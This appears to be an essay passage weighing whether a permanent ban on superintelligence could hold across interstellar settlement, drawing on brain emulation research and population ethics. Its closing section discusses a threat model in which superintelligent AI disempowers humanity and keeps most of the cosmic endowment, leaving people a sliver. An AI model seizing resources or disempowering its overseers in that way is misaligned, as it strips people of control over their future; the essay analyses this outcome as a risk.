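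With enough settlements, at least one is almost certain to break a ban on superintelligence. If 1,000 settlements each had a 0.01% chance per century of building it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did so within 1,000 years. With a million settlements, one would probably do so within the first few years.

Supporters of a permanent ban therefore face a dilemma. They could keep everyone close enough to Earth to police, which would give up nearly all of the cosmic endowment even if people had the technology to reach it. Or they could let people leave, but then the ban would probably last only until the least cautious settlement broke it. In that case, the ban would amount to a very long pause with no agreement on when to end it or how to do so safely.

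They might try to escape this dilemma by sending the enforcement with the settlers. The descendants of human inspectors might come to see the ban as a foreign superstition. Narrow monitoring software could look for large computers and cut their power, but settlers who could build a whole industry could probably learn to remove the software. Guardians based on AGI would be harder to defeat, but the two stricter bans forbid them.

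Settlers might also enforce the ban themselves. If superintelligence is likely to kill whoever builds it, every settlement has a strong reason not to build it. Settlements around different stars would also compete less than countries do, because they could hardly trade with or attack each other and so would gain little from winning. But there would still be competition within each settlement, and the same self-interest has not been enough to stop AI companies on Earth from pursuing superintelligence. Self-interest could make violations rarer, but with millions of settlements, they would have to be extraordinarily rare for the ban to hold.

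A civilisation could instead send only narrow probes, which would gather resources and build habitats but never do AI research. The probes could keep to this for a very long time by checking copies of their instructions against each other. However, once people arrived to live in the habitats, they could do AI research themselves. If the settled galaxies had no minds of any kind, they would contain little that most longtermists value.

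If star systems were easy to defend, a violation of the ban at one star might not matter much elsewhere. Forethought considers it possible that they will be strongly defence-dominant, meaning defenders can hold them even against much stronger attackers. Earth could not force such a system to obey the ban, but a superintelligence built there might not be able to conquer its neighbours either. This is the most hopeful possibility for people who have already settled other star systems, though it is hard to be confident that humans with limited tools could hold out against a superintelligence for millions of years.

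Even perfect defence would protect only the places that people had already reached. Suppose a probe is travelling at 99% of light speed to a galaxy a billion light-years away. If someone in the Milky Way built a superintelligence within a few million years of the launch, it could send slightly faster craft to overtake the probe and claim the galaxy first.

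## How much value could be realised there without superintelligence?

A civilization could settle every galaxy within reach and still make poor use of them. The value of each star depends on who lives around it and how well their lives go. For someone who sums welfare across lives, these factors could matter more than the number of galaxies settled, because computers might support vastly more minds than habitats could support people.

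### How many minds can one star support?

Bostrom's 2003 argument about delay relies on two population estimates. Both start from about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster:

- Biological humans: 10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people
- Digital minds: 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations a second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations a second per mind = 10³⁸ minds

Ten billion people is slightly more than the Earth's present population. The figure of 10⁴² operations per second comes from outline designs for planet-sized computers that engineers would have to build molecule by molecule, and 10¹⁷ operations per second is a fairly high estimate for a human brain. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a population of 10²⁵, which is 10¹⁵ times as large as ten billion.

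A gap that size could outweigh everything else. Suppose a permanent ban ruled out digital minds but guaranteed that biological people would fill every reachable galaxy. If a digital life is worth as much as a biological one, a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the same galaxies with digital minds would still have a thousand times the expected value. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the theory of value rather than oppose the ban.

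The gap is also partly due to Bostrom's choice of a deliberately conservative biological figure. His digital minds use a star's whole output, at about 38 watts each, while his ten billion people use almost none of it. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to build habitats for about 10¹⁸ people at 100 tonnes per person, as in the most crowded world ship design, if settlers could find enough water, carbon and nitrogen elsewhere. The digital population would then be about ten million times the biological one.

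On present computers, digital minds would use far more energy than people do. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author made its rough estimates partly with an AI model, estimates that emulating one human brain would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 700 watts per chip, they would draw 14 megawatts, more than 5,000 times the average person's share of the world's energy use.

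| Inhabitants | Assumption | Minds per star |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Roughly one Earth's population (Bostrom) | 10¹⁰ |
| Biological | Habitats made from half of Mercury | 10¹⁸ |
| Digital | Today's chips, powered by the whole star | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Digital | Planet-sized molecular computers (Bostrom) | 10²⁵ |

Engineers would have to make computers almost 400,000 times more efficient to get from the third row to the last. Something close to this is evidently physically possible, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

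### Copying a brain

A ban on superintelligence does not have to exclude digital minds. Whole brain emulation would put a human mind on a computer without making it any cleverer.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

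Making a brain emulation takes three steps. First, researchers record the brain's activity while the animal is alive. Second, after the animal dies, they preserve the brain, slice or expand it, image it finely enough to see each synapse (a connection between neurons), and trace the wiring to produce a map called a connectome. Third, they build a computer model from that map, adjust it until it matches the recorded activity, and connect it to a real or virtual body. The second step destroys the brain, so a human emulation would be a copy of somebody who had died.

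| Animal | Neurons | State of the work by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Connectome complete for decades; models reproduce some movements but cannot learn |
| Fruit fly | Over 125,000 | Several adult connectomes; models reproduce the behaviour of some circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | No full connectome |
| Human | 86 billion | Connections mapped in about a cubic millimetre of cortex |

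Some announcements sound more advanced than this. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have put a complete fruit fly brain emulation into a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the link between the model and the body, which was the new part. A 2025 model of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Its builders used data on mouse brains in general, so the model does not copy any particular mouse's brain.

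Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Schons, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. At the same price per neuron, a human brain would cost about $120 billion, or roughly 0.001% of the $10¹⁶ for one world ship.

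Finding out how the neurons behave is harder. No method can yet record every spike of every neuron across a whole brain in any animal, and nobody has faithfully emulated even the roundworm. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick concludes that measurement is a bigger obstacle than computing power to copying a particular person's brain (summarised in The Brighter Side of News, *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). A Stanford project plans to collect five years of data for a model of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

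Learning may be the hardest part to copy. Most models keep the strength of each synapse fixed, so they could at best behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The 2026 memo notes that drugs, hormones, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all change how people learn. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for updating its synapses might resemble the original person on a long course of medication, or might be insane. It would be terrible for a civilization to make trillions of copies before discovering such a mistake.

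Schons and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both expect a human emulation within the next few decades. The memo's author thinks general AI will arrive first and do the same work far more cheaply than an emulation, which would cost about $40,000 an hour to run. A permanent ban would rule out that alternative, and a civilization that needs thousands of years to invent its probes would have centuries to develop emulation.

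### Would fast or copied emulations be superintelligent?

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises the three ways to surpass human intelligence that Bostrom describes in his book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all.

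Emulation seems to lead directly to speed superintelligence. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) includes a passage from the book that gives an emulation on fast hardware as the simplest example. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

The first emulations would be much slower than that. The memo estimates a limit of about five times human speed, because thousands of chips would have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. A 2024 simulation with 86 billion simplified neurons ran at less than a hundredth of real-time speed. These limits apply to current hardware, but a permanent ban would have to work on whatever computers people build later. Governments could cap emulation speed, which is much easier to measure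 than intelligence.

Copying is harder to judge. A million copies of the best AI researcher would be a formidable team even if they worked at human speed. But if large numbers of human-level minds were enough to count as superintelligence, a ban would also have to forbid large numbers of people. The stronger worry is what the copies might build, since Bostrom, according to the guide, thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. The copies could also experiment on themselves, because digital minds would be easy to edit and duplicate.

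Fast emulations would also make the ban harder to keep. A society with a 5% chance per century of breaking the ban would have an even chance of keeping it for about 1,350 years. If its members thought and acted a thousand times faster, and the risk grew in proportion, it would have an even chance of keeping the ban for only about 16 months.

Existing proposals do not settle whether emulated people would be allowed to live normally. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters by a learning method. If regulators treated an emulation as an AI and its everyday learning as training, it would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 to 39 days, using the memo's estimates of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. The drafters presumably did not intend to outlaw living past that point, and an exception would be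 easy to write.

### Who could live there under each ban?

The superintelligence-only ban would allow the largest population. It need not reduce the number of lives, because emulations and artificial minds up to the human level could fill computers around every star. But it would exclude any experiences that only minds above the human level can have. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the best experiences of more complex minds might far exceed anything a human brain can support. If so, even this narrowest ban could give up a large share of the possible value, though nobody knows whether such experiences exist.

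Under the general-agent ban, emulations would be legal but artificial people would not, so the digital population would descend from scans of humans. A few thousand volunteers could be copied any number of times, but copies of the same person would start out identical, and on some views a galaxy of near-duplicates is worth much less than a varied one. The ban would also permit very simple minds that feel pleasure but pursue no goals. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could fill the galaxies with these minds without losing any value, but most other people would see little value in the result.

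A ban on digital minds would leave only biological inhabitants, perhaps with much longer lives or better genes. On the estimates above, this reduces the number of lives by a factor of 10⁷ to 10¹⁵. Anyone who judges outcomes by total welfare therefore has much more reason to fear this ban than the other two, even if crews and probes reach the same stars.

### Does the number of lives matter?

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy about how to compare populations of different sizes. The table uses invented numbers to show how much its theories differ on the value of two possible populations at a single star: 10²⁵ digital minds with a welfare of 5 each, or 10¹⁸ biological people with a welfare of 50 each.

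| Theory | Digital | Biological | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Digital, a million times over |
| Average welfare | 5 | 50 | Biological |
| Critical level of 10 | −5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Biological |
| Value that levels off early | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Nearly equal |
| Only human continuity counts | 0 | Positive | Biological |

The total view adds up everyone's welfare. The average view ignores the number of lives, so it gives little reason to settle other galaxies unless doing so makes lives better. Few philosophers accept the average view in its pure form, because it can favour creating miserable people as long as they are less miserable than everyone else.

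A critical-level view counts only the welfare above a positive threshold and subtracts any shortfall. In this example every digital life is worth living but falls below the threshold, so on this view each one makes the world worse. The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the digital lives also had a welfare of 50, the total and critical-level views would both favour them by a factor of ten million.

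The fourth row covers the case where value approaches a ceiling as total welfare grows. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people who live in harmony on Earth and, if they choose, beyond it. If that world were already halfway to the ceiling, either future around this one star would nearly reach it. A permanent ban would then sacrifice little value even if nobody ever reached another galaxy.

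Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this kind of view works. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which is probably full of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is nearly straight, so value would in practice keep growing in proportion to resources. If the ceiling applies only to humanity's own contribution, one has to decide how to count bad things. If good and bad each have their own ceiling, and one star system is enough to get halfway to either, then a single star system of misery would cancel half the value of a civilization that filled every other reachable star system with happy people.

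Adding good and bad before applying the ceiling avoids this, but has another strange result. If a million galaxies of misery balanced a million galaxies of happiness, one more happy planet could turn a worthless future into a mostly great one. These are serious objections, but the total view also has conclusions that few people can accept, such as preferring a tiny chance of settling the universe to a guaranteed utopia at home.

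Other people care mainly that human values or the human species continue. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* calls these "humanity forever" views. Someone who holds one might consider a universe of strange digital minds a loss, however happy those minds were. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one way this could happen, in which digital beings receive the vote, multiply faster than people and soon control how society is run. A ban on digital minds would protect what such a person values. Emulations are a borderline case, since they would begin with human memories and values but could edit themselves into something else.

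### Is a good future easy to reach?

The comparison so far assumes that a civilization with superintelligence would use the galaxies well. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that longtermists should worry about whether this happens roughly as much as they worry about survival. He defines "Surviving" as the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value, and "Flourishing" as how good the future is if humanity avoids that outcome.

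Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future. They think such futures are rare because a single mistake can remove much of a future's value. Many societies that practised slavery did not see it as a catastrophe, and many people now do not see factory farming as one. A future society might mistreat digital minds, give the galaxies to whoever arrives first, or ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural. On the total view, banning digital minds could be an example of the last mistake.

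They illustrate the point by treating the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the whole future is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, so superintelligence might achieve only a few percent of what is possible even if it never threatened anyone. A permanent ban would then seem to sacrifice less value. But a civilization under a ban can make the same mistakes, so this argument supports a ban only if people would choose better without superintelligence than with it.

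A civilization without superintelligence might make better use of space, because it would have more time to think before settling it. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that AI could drive such rapid industrial growth that space settlement begins within years or decades. Whoever was in charge would then divide up nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have, perhaps before understanding which minds are conscious. If superintelligence were banned, philosophers and scientists could debate consciousness for a thousand years before the first probe left.

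A superintelligent adviser could do much of that thinking in advance, spot errors that people are too biased to notice, and help people with different values make deals. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, doubt that everyone will come to agree about what is good, and put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. For example, someone who cares only about the Milky Way could leave distant galaxies to someone who wants as many happy lives as possible. They also warn that extortion could destroy the gains, since a group could threaten to create what others most hate unless those others meet its demands. Superintelligence could make both the deals and the threats more effective.

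The adviser might also be biased. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that the way developers train AI advisers could lead people to convenient beliefs, for instance that digital beings are mere tools. A company that owned billions of such beings would have an obvious motive to train its advisers this way. People could compare the advice of several independently trained systems, but they might still miss an error that all the systems shared.

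The worth of good advice again depends on the theory of value. In the five-factor model, perfect choices would make the future about 32 times better than average. On the total view, a ban on digital minds reduces value by a factor of at least ten million, so extra reflection could not make up for it unless it eventually led people to lift the ban. For those who value human continuity or think value levels off, avoiding a moral mistake could easily matter more than adding lives.

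### Is empty space a loss?

Some people deny that leaving the galaxies unsettled would be bad. They argue that nobody lives there to be deprived of anything, and that people who never exist cannot complain. Longtermists reply that a planet of flourishing people is better than a barren one, even if nobody would have complained had it stayed barren. This is an old disagreement in population ethics, and discoveries about probes or computers would not resolve it.

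A stronger challenge is that settlement could multiply suffering. Estimating the future's value as a product of factors between 0 and 1 rules out negative values, which *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls a major mistake, because humanity could easily produce a future worse than nothing. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, humans already keep tens of billions of farm animals in misery every year. Settlers could take animal farming with them, or fill new worlds with wild animals, most of which would starve or be eaten young.

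If a fraction f of all lives are terrible, and each terrible life is as bad as k good lives are good, a future is worth having only if

f < 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Someone who thinks one terrible life outweighs a thousand good ones would accept a future in which fewer than 0.1% of lives are terrible, but someone who thinks no number of good lives can compensate would accept only a future with no terrible lives. If one in a trillion of Bostrom's 10³⁸ digital minds had a terrible life, there would be 10²⁶ such lives, a thousand times his figure for the whole biological population.

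Moorhouse and MacAskill write that, from some suffering-focused and environmentalist perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as a permanent nature preserve. On these views, a ban on superintelligence would be a great success if it kept everyone near the Sun, but it could be among the worst options if it still allowed settlement, because cruel societies might form around distant stars with no one able to stop them. Superintelligence could police those societies, but it could also create suffering on a scale that humans never could.

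Alien civilizations or a few human dissidents could still settle the preserve, and keeping them out would require probes in every galaxy. Preventing suffering across the universe may therefore require much of the same technology as settling it.

### If superintelligence leaves humans a sliver

Superintelligence might let humans live well on a sliver of the cosmic endowment and keep the rest for itself. According to the LessWrong essay that gives four billion as the number of reachable galaxies, this is the most likely result of the present course. AI systems trained on human writing might care about humanity a little, as people might care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses.

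One reader objected that billionaires do not hand strangers a few dollars, and that sparing the Earth's sunlight would take a similarly small share of a superintelligence's resources. The author replied that humanity as a whole is much more noticeable than one stranger and would take few resources to preserve. Another commenter pointed out that people put some effort into saving endangered species. Both replies depend on the systems caring about people at least slightly, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

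A small fraction of the endowment could support a great many people. Bostrom's computers, powered by one star, could run 10²⁵ digital humans. If biological people settled the entire Milky Way under a ban, with ten billion around each of a hundred billion stars, there would be 10²¹ of them. There would be 10²⁹ if each star had as many people as habitats built from half of Mercury could hold. On the total view, one star with superintelligent help could therefore be worth ten thousand times as much as a biological Milky Way or a ten-thousandth as much, depending on how densely the biological people live.

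In a comment, the essay's author guesses that humanity has a 20% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of obtaining a significant part of the endowment. Permanent disempowerment accounts for most of the remaining probability. If "significant" means half, humans can expect about 1% of the endowment from building superintelligence soon. A permanent ban would be better for them if they could expect more than 1% under it and use that share equally well. The author does not recommend a permanent ban, but suggests that humanity might wait perhaps a thousand years and then build superintelligence on better terms.

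These percentages count only what humans receive. The value of the other 99% depends on the AI systems that hold it. If they are conscious and live well, the total view counts their lives too, and human disempowerment might reduce the future's value very little. If they feel nothing, nearly all of the endowment would be wasted, even if no human had died.
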